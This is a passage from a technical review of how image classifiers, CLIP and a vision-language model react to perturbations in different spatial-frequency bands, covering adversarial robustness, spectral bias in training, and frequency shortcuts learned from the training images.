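| dda | 1/2 to 5/8 | 0.8506 |
| ddd | 5/8 to 3/4 | 0.7702 |
| dad | 3/4 to 7/8 | 0.6915 |
| daa | 7/8 to 1 | 0.6473 |

On this reading, the similarity falls steadily with frequency, with no special band in the middle. A perturbation of equal size in every band would produce this pattern, because cosine similarity compares the perturbation with the image content in the same band, and photographs have little content at high frequencies. If the perturbation is at right angles to the image within a band, a similarity of 0.6473 means the perturbation is about 1.2 times as long as the image content there, and 0.9996 means it is about 3% as long. Equal perturbations in the two bands would give these values if the image had about 40 times as much content (measured as length) in the lowest band as in the other.

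The analysis shows where perturbations stand out against the picture, but not which band is easiest to attack. Zhang and colleagues' own attack changed coefficients step by step and kept each change that lowered the model's confidence in the correct class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, searching only band aaa succeeded on 95.5% of images with an average of 182 queries, while searching only daa succeeded on 63.7% with 263 queries. Band aaa was the best one to search, even though gradient-based perturbations were least conspicuous there. Searching aaa, daa and dad together succeeded on 99.5% of images, but took more queries on average (235) than aaa alone.

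### CLIP and vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers trained on labelled images to models trained on images and text together. CLIP, the best known, learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Unlike the ResNets above, it is not a standard model, because it learned from captions and its image encoders in these tests are transformers.

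In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP is most vulnerable at mid-to-high frequencies. On ImageNet, low frequencies held 9.8%, 11.0% and 10.7% of the gradient energy for three encoders that take 224-pixel images, and 5.2% for one that takes 336-pixel images. The rest was in the mid-to-high range.

They also ran projected gradient descent within one frequency band at a time, looking for the perturbation that moved the image's vector furthest. Perturbations at frequencies below 30 cycles moved it little, especially for $\ell_\infty$ budgets under 4/255 (pixel values are stored in steps of 1/255). A low-frequency attack needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255, and at that budget it left visible wavy marks.

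The gradient shares are less decisive than they look because they are totals for bands of very different sizes. Nie and colleagues give 0 to 30 as an example of a low band. If the low band in their gradient measurement has the same limit, it contains about 5.6% of the coefficients of a 224-pixel image but about 10% of the gradient energy, so an average low-frequency coefficient has about twice the gradient energy of an average one elsewhere. With a limit of 40 cycles, the band would contain 10% of the coefficients, and the two averages would be about equal. Either way, CLIP's gradient energy is spread much more evenly over the spectrum than "most vulnerable at mid-to-high frequencies" suggests. This does not affect the finding that low-frequency attacks need larger budgets, which compares what an attacker can do in each band.

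Vision-language models add a language model to an image encoder and answer questions about pictures. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 400 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench, a test of image understanding. They ran projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, either without restriction or within one band:

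| Attack | Success rate | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any frequency | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

With 400 questions, the sampling error on each success rate is about 2 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the bands. The budget of 8/255 is also large enough for nearly every attack to change the answer. Nie and colleagues saw the widest gap between bands at budgets below 4/255, and a test at 8/255 would miss such a gap. Wani and colleagues' experiment shows that no band is safe at this strength, but it does not show that all bands are equally sensitive.

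Random noise gave a similar result. Wani and colleagues added low-frequency, high-frequency or full-spectrum noise at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255, and about half of the answers changed in each case. That is surprisingly high, since the same model changed its answer for only 12% of rotated images and 19% of images with misleading text. Their formula also doesn't rescale the noise after filtering it, so a low-frequency filter that keeps a tenth of the coefficients would leave about a tenth of the squared length. Equal damage from this shorter noise would mean that the model is more sensitive to low frequencies per unit of noise length.

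### Where "low and mid" holds and where it fails

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between average-case and worst-case measures. Guo and colleagues' two experiments, which used the same type of network on the same dataset, allow a rough estimate of the size of that difference. The squared perturbation was 2.5 times as large at $r=1/8$ as for the full spectrum. By the margin formula for linear classifiers, the low band would therefore hold about 40% of the gradient energy in 1.6% of the coefficients.

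By the two formulas, random noise in the low band would change the score about 5 times as much as full-spectrum noise of the same length ($\sqrt{0.4\times 64}\approx 5.1$). An attacker who knows the gradient would still do better in the other 98.4% of the coefficients, because they hold the remaining 60% of the energy. The attacker would need a perturbation 1.3 times as long as the unrestricted one if confined to those coefficients, and 1.6 times as long if confined to the low band.

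This is only an estimate, because a ResNet-50 is not linear. The same arithmetic gives about 17% of the energy at $r=1/16$, which is more per coefficient than at $r=1/8$, yet random noise did less harm at $r=1/16$. Still, the estimate suggests that the two measures can differ for a real network in the same way as in the linear example with 100 coefficients.

The claim is therefore safest for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, when "sensitive" refers to random noise or to the energy per coefficient. Even there, the lowest few cycles are an exception, and "mid" needs an upper limit because the best-supported range runs from a few cycles to only about 31 of the possible 112. For the SVHN model, "low" is accurate but "mid" is doubtful.

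The claim fails for CIFAR-10 if its terms describe frequency relative to the image's own spectrum, because standard models are sensitive up to the highest frequencies in CIFAR-10 images. Measured in cycles per image, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results mostly agree. The highest frequencies in CIFAR-10 images are still low for ImageNet, and standard models for both datasets are sensitive to noise at, say, 12 cycles per image.

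Worst-case evidence suggests that CLIP, unlike ResNet-50, is more sensitive to mid and high frequencies, while the average-case evidence depends on where the low band ends. The difference between the models is probably real. About 10% of CLIP's gradient energy lies at low frequencies, even though Nie and colleagues' example of a low band extends to 30 cycles, while the estimate for ResNet-50 puts 40% below about 14 cycles. However, the CLIP figure comes from gradients and the ResNet-50 figure from the length of successful perturbations, and none of these studies measured both models in the same way.

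## Do networks learn low frequencies first?

Networks trained by gradient descent fit slowly varying functions first, and on photographs they usually learn low spatial frequencies first too. But learning a frequency early does not imply high sensitivity to it. On CIFAR-10, input gradients are largest at low frequencies only in the first epochs (passes through the training images), and at high frequencies for most of training. Early learning is therefore only a possible explanation for why standard ImageNet classifiers react strongly to low-frequency noise.

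### Two meanings of frequency

Spectral bias concerns the frequency of the function that turns images into scores, not spatial frequency, which describes a pattern inside one image. The function's frequency is how often the score rises and falls as the input moves a given distance, for example while one photograph gradually fades into another. *Frequency Principle* (2019) calls this "response frequency", and another common name is function frequency.

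A classifier can have a low function frequency while depending on high spatial frequencies, or the reverse. If the score is five times the image's coefficient at 16 cycles, it is linear in that coefficient, so its function frequency is very low, yet it depends only on the finest stripes a CIFAR-10 image can hold along a side. If the score is the sine of 100 times the average brightness, it goes through many cycles as the image gets lighter, but it depends only on spatial frequency zero.

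Both kinds of frequency matter to an attacker. *Frequency Principle* points out that a function with strong high-frequency components can change a lot after a small change to the image, as happens with adversarial examples. Spatial frequency matters when choosing which patterns to add to the image. According to *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), researchers have reported that networks learn low frequencies before high ones for both kinds. However, the theory of spectral bias is mainly about the frequencies of functions.

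### Fitting sums of sine waves

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into flat-faced regions and computes a linear function in each. If the network has $d$ inputs, its Fourier component at function frequency $k$ shrinks as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, but can shrink as slowly as $k^{-2}$ in directions perpendicular to the faces between regions.

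The number of regions and the steepest slope of the function together limit how large the high-frequency components can be. The slope depends on the size of the weights, which gradient descent increases only gradually, so large high-frequency components take time to develop.

To test whether networks learn low frequencies first, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5, on 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, both when all waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. In the second case, the highest-frequency wave contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the lowest, but the network still fitted it last. When the researchers made small random changes to the weights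 of a trained network, its fit to the high-frequency waves worsened most.

They also added a wave to the labels of two MNIST classes, with a value that depended on the length of the image vector. Low-frequency waves damaged the network's performance on clean labels from the start. With high-frequency waves, the error on clean labels first fell and then rose, because the network learned the true labels before the wave. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) reports that networks also learn low frequencies first on MNIST and CIFAR-10, along the direction in which the images vary most. All of these experiments concern function frequency.

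### Why parts of the error shrink at different speeds

For very wide networks, there is an exact account of the order. If a network has enough units, its weights hardly change during training, and the whole process behaves like a linear system. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, start from this result. Let $y$ be the vector of training labels and $u(t)$ the network's outputs after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Then

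$$\|y-u(t)\|\approx\Bigl(\sum_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,(v_i\cdot y)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

where $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix known as the kernel. Its entry for two training inputs says, roughly, how much a step that corrects the output on one changes the output on the other. Each step multiplies the part of the error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, whatever happens to the other parts. The time needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda_i$.

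If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency should therefore take about 100 times as long to learn. Basri and colleagues found that the time real networks took to cut the error to 5% grew as $k^{1.94}$ for a shallow network and a deep one, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a deep residual network. They also trained a network on the sum of two waves, of frequency 4 and 14. It fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs and the whole function after about 22,000. The eigenvalues imply a factor of only about 15 if both waves have to reach the same accuracy, so this example shows that the lower frequency is learned first but does not test the $k^2$ scaling.

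These assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of image classification. On a sphere of dimension $d$, Basri and colleagues expect the time needed to learn a function of frequency $k$ to grow roughly as $k^d$. If photographs were spread evenly over a sphere with thousands of dimensions, all but the lowest-frequency functions would be unlearnable. Photographs aren't spread this way, and Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated surface of lower dimension. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the kernel account as an explanation for certain situations. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that the strength of the bias depends on the activation function, and that ReLUs weaken it because they allow sharp bends.

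### From functions to photographs

A linear model shows why low spatial frequencies should also come first. Let the score be $s=\sum_f w_f x_f$, where $x_f$ is the image's coefficient at frequency $f$. Call the average of $x_f^2$ over the training images the power $p_f$, and the average of $x_f$ times the target $y$ the correlation $c_f$. Assume that coefficients at different frequencies are uncorrelated, which is roughly true if any pattern is as likely to appear in one part of a picture as in another. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, with weights that start at zero, then gives

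$$\frac{dw_f}{dt}=\eta\,(c_f-p_f w_f),\qquad w_f(t)=\frac{c_f}{p_f}\bigl(1-e^{-\eta p_f t}\bigr)$$

Each weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the power at its frequency, so $p_f$ has the same role as the eigenvalue in the kernel account. If power falls as $1/f^2$, a pattern at 10 cycles takes 100 times as long to learn as one at 1 cycle. With the exponent of 2.1 that Das and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, it takes about 126 times as long.

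The model learns low spatial frequencies first only because photographs have larger coefficients at those frequencies. Function frequency doesn't affect the order, because the model is linear throughout. Rescaling the images so that every frequency had the same power would make all the weights converge at the same speed.

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, worked out the learning speeds for a model one step closer to a real classifier. It has a convolutional layer, which slides one filter across the image, and a fully connected layer, with no ReLUs. Here the class-average images, broken down into separate patterns, determine what the network learns and when. If $a$ is the amount of a pattern that the network's predictions already contain, $a_0$ its small starting value and $s_\alpha$ its final value, then

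$$a(t)=\frac{s_\alpha}{1+(s_\alpha/a_0-1)\,e^{-2n\eta d s_\alpha t}}$$

for images $n$ pixels wide. The factor $d$ is 1 for a flat pattern and about 0.71 for any other wave. The curve stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off, and the wait is roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$. In experiments where each class was a single cosine wave with a randomly chosen frequency, the measured curves matched the formula.

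This test supports the $1/f^2$ argument only indirectly. For these images $s_\alpha$ is proportional to the wave's amplitude, so if amplitude falls as $1/f$, a wave at 10 cycles takes roughly 10 times as long to learn as one at a single cycle, compared with 100 times in the one-layer model. The two layers start small and each grows in proportion to the other, so the learning speed depends on the correlation between image and label and not directly on power. Except for the flat image, frequency doesn't appear in the formula, so the network learns a strong fine pattern before a weak coarse one.

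Pinson and colleagues also found that the filter keeps only the strongest frequencies of each pattern. These grow fastest, and once they have reduced the error, little error remains for the weaker ones to correct. With four classes of CIFAR-10, the filter contained only a few dominant frequencies at every stage. They call this a dominant frequency bias and say it seems at odds with spectral bias, since the dominant frequencies could be high. In photographs, the two biases mostly agree because the dominant frequencies are usually low.

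### Amplitude before phase

Pinson and colleagues also trained a deeper network with ReLUs on CIFAR-10. Like the linear networks, it learned the strongest patterns in the class averages first, but it reached a lower error than a linear network that had learned the same patterns. It must have used something that class averages do not contain. One candidate is phase, the position of each wave's crests, which determines where edges lie. Amplitude measures only the wave's strength.

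Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to tell photographs of cotton from lace in patches of 16×16 pixels. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the two classes. Early in training it did about equally well on both, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones.

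They then proved, for a single artificial neuron and synthetic data, that phases are very hard to learn when all frequencies have the same power. Learning them takes more than roughly $N^3$ training examples for inputs with $N$ pixels. That would be about 17 million for a 16×16 patch, though the theorem gives only the scaling. With a power spectrum like that of photographs, the number can grow almost in proportion to $N$, even if the spectrum gives no clue to the class. Ricci and colleagues stress that learning amplitudes before phases is separate from the order in which networks learn frequencies. But their result means that the spectrum of photographs affects what kind of information a network can learn quickly, as well as at which frequencies.

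### Measuring the bias in real classifiers

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) uses two indirect measures, because computing the full Fourier transform of a function with 3,072 inputs is infeasible. The first extends the label-noise test of Rahaman and colleagues to ten classes. During training, part of the probability in each CIFAR-10 label was moved from the correct class to the others, and the amount moved rose and fell in a wave as the length of the image vector changed. The researchers then compared the network's loss on clean labels with its loss on the wavy ones, since a gap opens between the two when the network has learned the wave.

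Modern convolutional networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but had not learned the highest-frequency ones after 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily. So spectral bias exists in accurate image classifiers, but it is weaker in larger ones.

For the second measure, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues moved in a straight line between pairs of validation images and measured how quickly the network's output varied along the way. On CIFAR-10, this function frequency rose during training between images of different classes and fell between images of the same class. More accurate models had a larger gap between these two frequencies. On ImageNet, the between-class frequency also rose, but the within-class frequency fell for some networks, such as ResNets, and rose for others. The simple account, in which the learned function's frequency rises everywhere, therefore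 holds consistently only for paths between classes.

One of their experiments connects the two meanings of frequency. They kept the function frequency of the label wave fixed and varied its direction, choosing the directions from diagonal Fourier waves. A CIFAR-10 network learned the label wave most easily when the direction had a low but nonzero spatial frequency. (The figure caption and the text name different networks.) They list three possible causes without settling on one: training images lie more densely along low-frequency directions, photographs have smaller coefficients at high frequencies, or the preference comes from convolution.

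The second cause could produce the result almost by itself. The label wave had a frequency of 0.038, so the image's coefficient has to change by about 26 to complete one cycle. Photographs differ much less at high spatial frequencies than at low ones, so the labels would hardly vary along those directions and the network would have little to learn there.

### Does early learning mean high sensitivity?

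In the linear model, the frequencies learned first can be the ones the trained model is least sensitive to. After long training, $w_f$ approaches $c_f/p_f$, which does not depend on the speed of learning. If every frequency correlates equally well with the label, $c_f$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_f}$, or $1/f$, so the final weight is proportional to $f$. The weights are the gradient of the score, so the trained model is then most sensitive to the highest frequencies. The table gives the weights in units where the final weight at one cycle is 1, with time measured in multiples of $1/(\eta p_1)$.

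| Training time | Weight at 1 cycle | Weight at 4 cycles | Weight at 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 10.1 |
| End of training | 1.00 | 4.00 | 16.0 |

The peak moves from low frequencies to the highest. Its position grows with the square root of the training time, so reaching twice the frequency takes four times as long.

*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022) reports the same shift in a real network. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and computed the spectrum of its input gradient after every epoch, averaged over the test images. The peak moved from low through middle to high frequencies in about 20 epochs and stayed at high frequencies for the remaining 180 or so. A ResNet-18 behaved similarly, and on a subset of ImageNet the gradient also moved quickly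 to middle and high frequencies. Each spectrum is scaled to its own maximum, so the plots do not show overall sensitivity.

The network still made little use of high frequencies, even though its gradients were largest there by the end of training. The trained network classified 81.5% of test images correctly when Lin and colleagues kept only frequencies up to 12 cycles, and 15.9% when they kept only those above 12. Guessing would give 10%. Test accuracy had risen fastest in the first 15 epochs, while the gradient was still shifting to higher frequencies.

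Lin and colleagues changed the data to find out what sets the order in which a network learns frequencies early in training. They added a high-frequency peak to CIFAR-10 images, using a different filter for each class in one version and the same filters for all classes in another. In both versions, the gradient spectrum followed the spectrum of the images during the first three epochs, although the new peak gave the network useful information only in the first version. They also replaced the low frequencies of each image with those of an image from another class and kept the original label. The network still began with the low frequencies, but it moved on to the high ones much earlier. The power spectrum of the images therefore strongly influences the early order, even at frequencies where power is of little use for predicting the label.

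The same reversal occurs with function frequency. The slope of a sine wave is proportional to its frequency. So once a network has fitted Rahaman and colleagues' ten waves of equal amplitude, the three highest-frequency waves, which it learns last, account for 64% of the average squared slope, and the lowest-frequency wave accounts for 0.3%.

Real training may stop well short of the last row of the table. Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the linear model, it changes the final weight to $c_f/(p_f+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. The weights then peak at the frequency where the power equals $\mu$ and fall beyond it. If $\mu$ is 1% of the power at one cycle, the peak is at 10 cycles. Having more weights than training images has a similar effect. Gradient descent from zero then ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the labels,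 which favours frequencies where the images have large coefficients, so small weights are enough. In both cases, some preference for low frequencies remains after training converges.

High frequencies can also remain unlearned. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* notes that high-frequency error often persists after the loss has stopped improving. In *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026), an image generator similarly ended training with the right amount of low-frequency content but too little at some high frequencies. Unlike a generator, though, a classifier doesn't have to reproduce the fine detail of its training images and only needs whatever helps it assign the label.

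For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the order of learning explains frequency sensitivity in the first epochs but not in the finished model. For ImageNet, it may contribute to the low-frequency sensitivity if weight decay or early stopping holds back the high-frequency weights, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Where in the spectrum the label information lies also matters, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 both the lower and the higher frequencies within the bottom half of the spectrum contribute. Some sensitivity to low frequencies may not come from the images. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) describes convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with the low frequencies filtered out, and in at least one case the network ended up more sensitive to low frequencies than before training.

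## How do the training images shape the sensitivity?

A classifier becomes sensitive to the frequencies it uses to tell classes apart, and the training images determine which frequencies are useful. Photographs contain information about their labels in several frequency bands, including some in which people see almost nothing. Sensitivity also depends on how much the images vary in each band, because a classifier needs much larger weights to use a band in which they hardly vary.

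### Several bands carry information about the label

Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on severely filtered images and tested them on images filtered the same way. When the filter left only the lowest frequencies, the images looked like blurred patches of colour, but the models still classified over 30% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When it left only high frequencies, the images were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make anything visible, yet the models classified about 50% correctly.

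Milder filters reduced accuracy only slightly. A CIFAR-10 model that received only frequencies up to 7 cycles along each side classified 92.4% of test images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the standard model. On ImageNet, a model limited to frequencies up to 22 cycles along each side reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the standard model, although it received only 4% of the coefficients. In general, accuracy dropped much faster when the filter removed low frequencies than when it removed high ones.

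Ordinary networks use some of the high-frequency information too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 test images at 12 cycles and gave each part to a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images. They show eight images for which the network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely see anything, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. Such images are probably exceptions, since the ResNet-50 of Lin and colleagues recognised few test images from frequencies above 12 cycles.

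Filtering out an image's high frequencies is a perturbation. If it changes the predicted label, the network can't be both correct on that image and robust under a perturbation budget larger than the part removed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images but tested them on the original ones:

| Cut-off | Accuracy after training on lower frequencies | Accuracy after training on higher frequencies |
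|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 cycles | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 cycles | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 cycles | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A network trained on unfiltered images reached 85.6%, and guessing gives 10%. They conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better than the link between high frequencies and labels. That holds in their test, but the test doesn't measure how much information the high band contains. The networks in the right-hand column fitted 94% to 99% of their training images, but those images had no large low-frequency coefficients, and the test images did. Yin and colleagues used the same filter in training and testing, so their models are better evidence about the information in each band.

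The labels also affect this sensitivity. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one network on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another on randomly shuffled ones. After one epoch, the first network could classify about 40% of the training images using only frequencies up to 4 cycles. The second learned hardly anything from those frequencies, even by the end of training. The researchers conjecture that networks prefer low frequencies because people chose and labelled the photographs, and people mostly go by what is visible at low frequencies.

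### Why a faint band can get the largest weight

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the information in a band relates to the sensitivity there. Suppose each image has one low-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, and there are two equally common classes. Within each class, the coefficients vary independently and follow a normal distribution. If the class averages differ by $\Delta$ in a band and the variance within each class is $\sigma^2$, the classifier that makes the fewest errors gives that band the weight

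$$w=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}$$

The quantity $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ measures how well the band separates the classes.

| Quantity | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages, $\Delta$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| Variance within a class, $\sigma^2$ | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Separation, $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weight, $\Delta/\sigma^2$ | 1 | 20 |
| Share of gradient energy | 0.25% | 99.75% |
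| Change that flips the label of an average image | 1 | 0.05 |

The two bands are equally informative. Either one alone gives 69% accuracy, and both together give 76%. But the classifier is 20 times as sensitive in the high band, where the images vary least. A change of one standard deviation flips the label in either band, so the classifier is equally sensitive in both relative to the images' natural variation. An attacker is limited by the absolute size of the change, however, so the high band is much easier to attack. The 20-fold difference in standard deviation is a 400-fold difference in variance, which is the ratio between 1 cycle and 20 cycles if power falls as $1/f^2$.

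A classifier can be as sensitive to a nearly useless band as to a useful one. If $\Delta$ in the high band falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, the high-band weight falls to 1, the same as the low-band weight. The high band then separates the classes only 1/400 as well as the low band does and raises accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. High sensitivity at a frequency is therefore weak evidence that the classifier needs that frequency.

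The rule fits the fully trained linear model of the previous section, whose weights grew with frequency, but it doesn't fit standard ImageNet networks. High frequencies alone allow about 50% accuracy on ImageNet, so under the rule these networks should be very sensitive there, but their measured sensitivity to random noise is highest at low and mid frequencies. Real networks evidently don't use all the information the best linear classifier would. The frequency bands may also share some information, whereas the example assumes they are independent.

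### Moving the decision boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in separate DCT bands on three datasets. On MNIST and ImageNet, standard networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across the spectrum. They argue that a network's decision boundaries lie close to the images only along directions that help it separate the classes.

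The two-band rule also gives a direction with no class difference a weight of zero, and so an infinite margin. Measured margins stay finite partly because training sets are finite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculate this effect for a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples. The classifier's weight along an informative direction is proportional to the size $\epsilon$ of the class signal. On the same scale, chance correlations give each uninformative direction a random weight of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt N$, which is about 1% of $\sigma$ with 10,000 examples.

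Researchers tested whether the small margins at low frequencies come from the images or from the network. They reversed the table of DCT coefficients in every image, swapping the lowest frequencies with the highest, and trained networks of the same architecture on the reversed images. The reversal is invertible, so it loses no information, and it leaves the image size and labels unchanged. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins also reversed, with the small ones now at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins changed little because they had varied little with frequency in the original images.

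This is the best evidence that the training images shape the sensitivity, because only the location of the information changed. The match was not an exact mirror image, though. A ResNet-50 also reached only 68.1% on reversed ImageNet, against 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet. Some of that gap may come from shorter training (68 of the planned 90 epochs), but convolutional networks may also be less suited to reversed images. Reversal also moves the class differences and the variances together, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

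Removing information from the training images has a similar effect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the convolutional network DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest-frequency 16×16 DCT coefficients in each channel (up to 7.5 cycles along each side). The margins at the missing frequencies became very large. The network still classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, about 3 percentage points below the standard network. The margins also grew when they trained a network on ordinary images and then for a few more epochs on the filtered ones.

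To test whether the effect was reversible, they then trained a network on both low-pass and high-pass copies of CIFAR-10. After 30 more epochs on the low-pass copies alone, accuracy on the high-pass copies fell from 57.3% to 10.0%, and the margins at high frequencies grew. Another 30 epochs on both kinds raised the accuracy to 59.1% and restored the boundaries.

A network can have large margins in a frequency band that contains useful information. A ResNet-18 reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST images without their lowest 14×14 DCT coefficients (out of 28×28), so the remaining coefficients are almost enough to identify a digit. Standard MNIST networks nevertheless have large margins at high frequencies. The decision boundaries depend on the features that a network uses, and weight decay is one possible reason why it ignores a faint band, since using that band would require large weights.

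### Training with part of the spectrum missing

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, compared how much networks depend on each frequency band on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 64×64 images. They divided the 64 frequencies of an 8×8 DCT block, as in JPEG, into four bands of 16. During training, they randomly set a share of the coefficients in one band to zero. They trained 36 ResNet-18 models for each dataset, one for each combination of four bands and nine shares, and tested them on unfiltered images.

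Dropping 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest band made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Apart from one coefficient, the lowest band covers half of the frequency range along each side on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ending at 8 and 56 cycles respectively.

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose networks scored at most 20% after training without low frequencies. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and tested on unfiltered images. The difference probably comes from the 10% of low-frequency coefficients that were kept in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If the random draw changes during training, as the description suggests, each low-frequency coefficient still appears in about one image in ten, and the network learns to use it. With a filter that always removes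 the same frequencies, the network never sees them and can't learn to use them.

Maiya and colleagues also ran gradient-based attacks on standard models, restricted to one frequency at a time, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Higher-frequency attacks did more damage on CIFAR-10, while lower-frequency attacks did more on the other two datasets. The restriction was only approximate because, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, taking the sign of the gradient spreads part of the perturbation to other frequencies. That may be one reason why the CIFAR-10 results look more uneven across frequencies here than in the $\ell_2$ margins of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

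### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also come to depend on a small set of frequencies specific to one class, which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call a frequency shortcut in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They made artificial 32×32 images in four classes. One class contained waves from a single frequency band, and the others covered at least three bands. A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first whichever band they chose, even the highest. An early preference for low frequencies therefore depends on what distinguishes the classes.

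They found similar behaviour on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset. Zebra photographs have more energy than the other classes at middle and high frequencies, hummingbird photographs have less at almost all frequencies, and a ResNet-18 learned both classes faster than the rest. To find shortcuts, they removed one frequency at a time, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept only the top 5% for each class. Networks still recognised container ships and Siamese cats from these few frequencies. When the researchers applied the same filters to images of other classes, the networks tended to label those images as container ships or Siamese cats.

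Removing frequencies one at a time can miss combinations that matter only together, so Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for sets of frequencies. They divided the spectrum into large patches, tried many random selections of 60% of the patches, and kept the selections that gave the lowest loss for a class. They then repeated this with smaller and smaller patches inside the ones they had kept. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies were left. On ImageNet-10, the search found six classes in which a network recognised at least 60% of the filtered images, while the older method found two.

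On the full ImageNet, convolutional networks and transformers both had such classes. The most extreme was "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the unfiltered images and 94% of the filtered ones, so the 95% of frequencies that the filter removed had been lowering its accuracy on this class.

The 94% is based on the 2025 criterion, which counts only how many images of the class the network still recognises. The 2023 study also checked how many images of other classes the network then assigned to that class. A set of frequencies that leaves a fine mesh might make almost any picture look like a window screen. The result shows that these frequencies are enough to produce the label, but not that the network normally depends on them.

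Whether shortcuts do harm depends on the test images. The 2025 study compared classes with and without shortcuts on several variants of ImageNet. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy on images with noise, blur or weather effects, which mostly preserve texture, and lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which do not. They also did better under a single-step gradient attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and the researchers suggest that shortcuts may make a model more robust. The evidence for this is thin, because these classes were also easier to classify without any attack, and a single-step attack is weaker than projected gradient descent.

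A heat map or gradient profile averages over all classes, so it can hide differences between them. A shortcut also isn't necessarily one fixed set of frequencies. When Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio repeated their search five times on CIFAR-10, the sets they found for "airplane" looked alike as images but consisted of different frequencies, with stripes in different directions.

### Image size or image content?

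CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in both image size and content, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same image size but different heat maps. Bernhard and colleagues also trained networks on filtered versions of both datasets, and accuracy followed the same pattern as when they filtered only the test images. Most of the label information in SVHN is therefore at low frequencies, while in CIFAR-10 it is spread across the spectrum.

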